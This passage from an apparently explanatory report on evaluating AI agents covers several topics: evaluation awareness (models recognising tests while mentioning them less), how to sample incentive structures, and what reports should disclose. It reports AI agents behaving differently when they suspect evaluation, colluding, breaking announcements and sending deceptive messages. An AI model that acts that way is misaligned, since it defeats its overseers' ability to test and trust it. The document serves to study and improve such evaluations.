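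Newer models may recognize tests more often but mention it less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When AISI asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. An evaluator who searched only for such remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen. However, the question may have made the models suspicious, so Opus 4.6 may have suspected a test less than 45.5 per cent of the time while it was working.

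It is less clear how much awareness of being evaluated changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had little effect on open-weight reasoning models, while Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

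Evaluators can vary the consequences of the test by telling some groups that the result will affect the model's release and others that it won't, provided both statements are true. Perrault and Wilder found that two models became much less cooperative when the prompt described the exercise as a scored evaluation, so a statement like this can change how agents behave. Finding no difference between the groups would be weaker evidence than finding one, because the agents may not believe what they were told.

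### Choosing which incentives to test

Since evaluators cannot test every combination of reward rule, co-players, channels and penalties, they need a way to choose.

Sampling the incentives that customers already use shows how often agents misbehave in practice, but it can easily miss rare cases. If one deployment in 100 rewards agents in a way that leads to collusion, a random sample of 50 deployments will miss all such cases about 60 per cent of the time. The evaluator also needs access to customers' instructions, which may change.

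Evaluators should sample many incentive structures, even if that means running each one fewer times. In Shi's six repeated games, Claude Opus 4.6 broke an average of 33 per cent of its announcements, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between games. If six games were drawn at random from a population that varied this much, their average would have a standard error of about 9 points, however many times each game was run.

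Searching for the worst case is better at finding rare dangers, but it doesn't show how common they are. It also produces false alarms. Suppose agents fail 10 per cent of the time under each of 100 reward rules, and the evaluator runs each rule 20 times. About four rules will show a failure rate of 25 per cent or more by chance. The evaluator therefore has to rerun the worst cases before reporting them.

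An evaluator needs the fewest conditions when testing only where theory predicts a change in behavior. For the two sellers, the evaluator could test a 0.6 and a 0.9 chance of another round, on either side of the 0.75 threshold. This approach misses effects that the theory leaves out. A simple theory of payoffs would not have predicted that multiplying the penalties would change Grok's cooperation, or that aligned agents would send the highest share of deceptive messages.

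A few comparisons chosen from theory are a sensible start, because they show with little testing whether a model responds to incentives at all. Before releasing a general-purpose model, a developer should also search for incentives that make it behave badly, then check how often customers use similar ones. A company with one known use can concentrate on its own reward rule and the changes it is likely to make to that rule.

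### What a report should disclose

Readers need to know a test's conditions to judge whether its result applies to their own agents. Shi recommends stating whether agents must make announcements, whether payoffs are explicit, whether the test assigns roles and whether the task prompts deception. A fuller list would cover the whole incentive structure, as in this example for the settlement experiment.

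| What to disclose | Settlement experiment |
|---|---|
| Reward rule | Settlement survival, then a ranking by gold; no payoff table |
| What agents knew of it | The survival rule, the ranking and a private goal of one sentence |
| Co-players | Three copies of GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort, with the same or different goals |
| Channels | One optional public and one optional private message per round |
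| Enforcement | No reputation system and no action for punishing false reports |
| Horizon | Ten rounds, or fewer if the settlement died |
| Independent groups | 50 per condition |

A report should also say whether the agents knew when the game would end. The number of independent groups matters because agents in the same settlement read each other's messages. The 6,000 agent-rounds therefore contain only 50 independent results for each condition.
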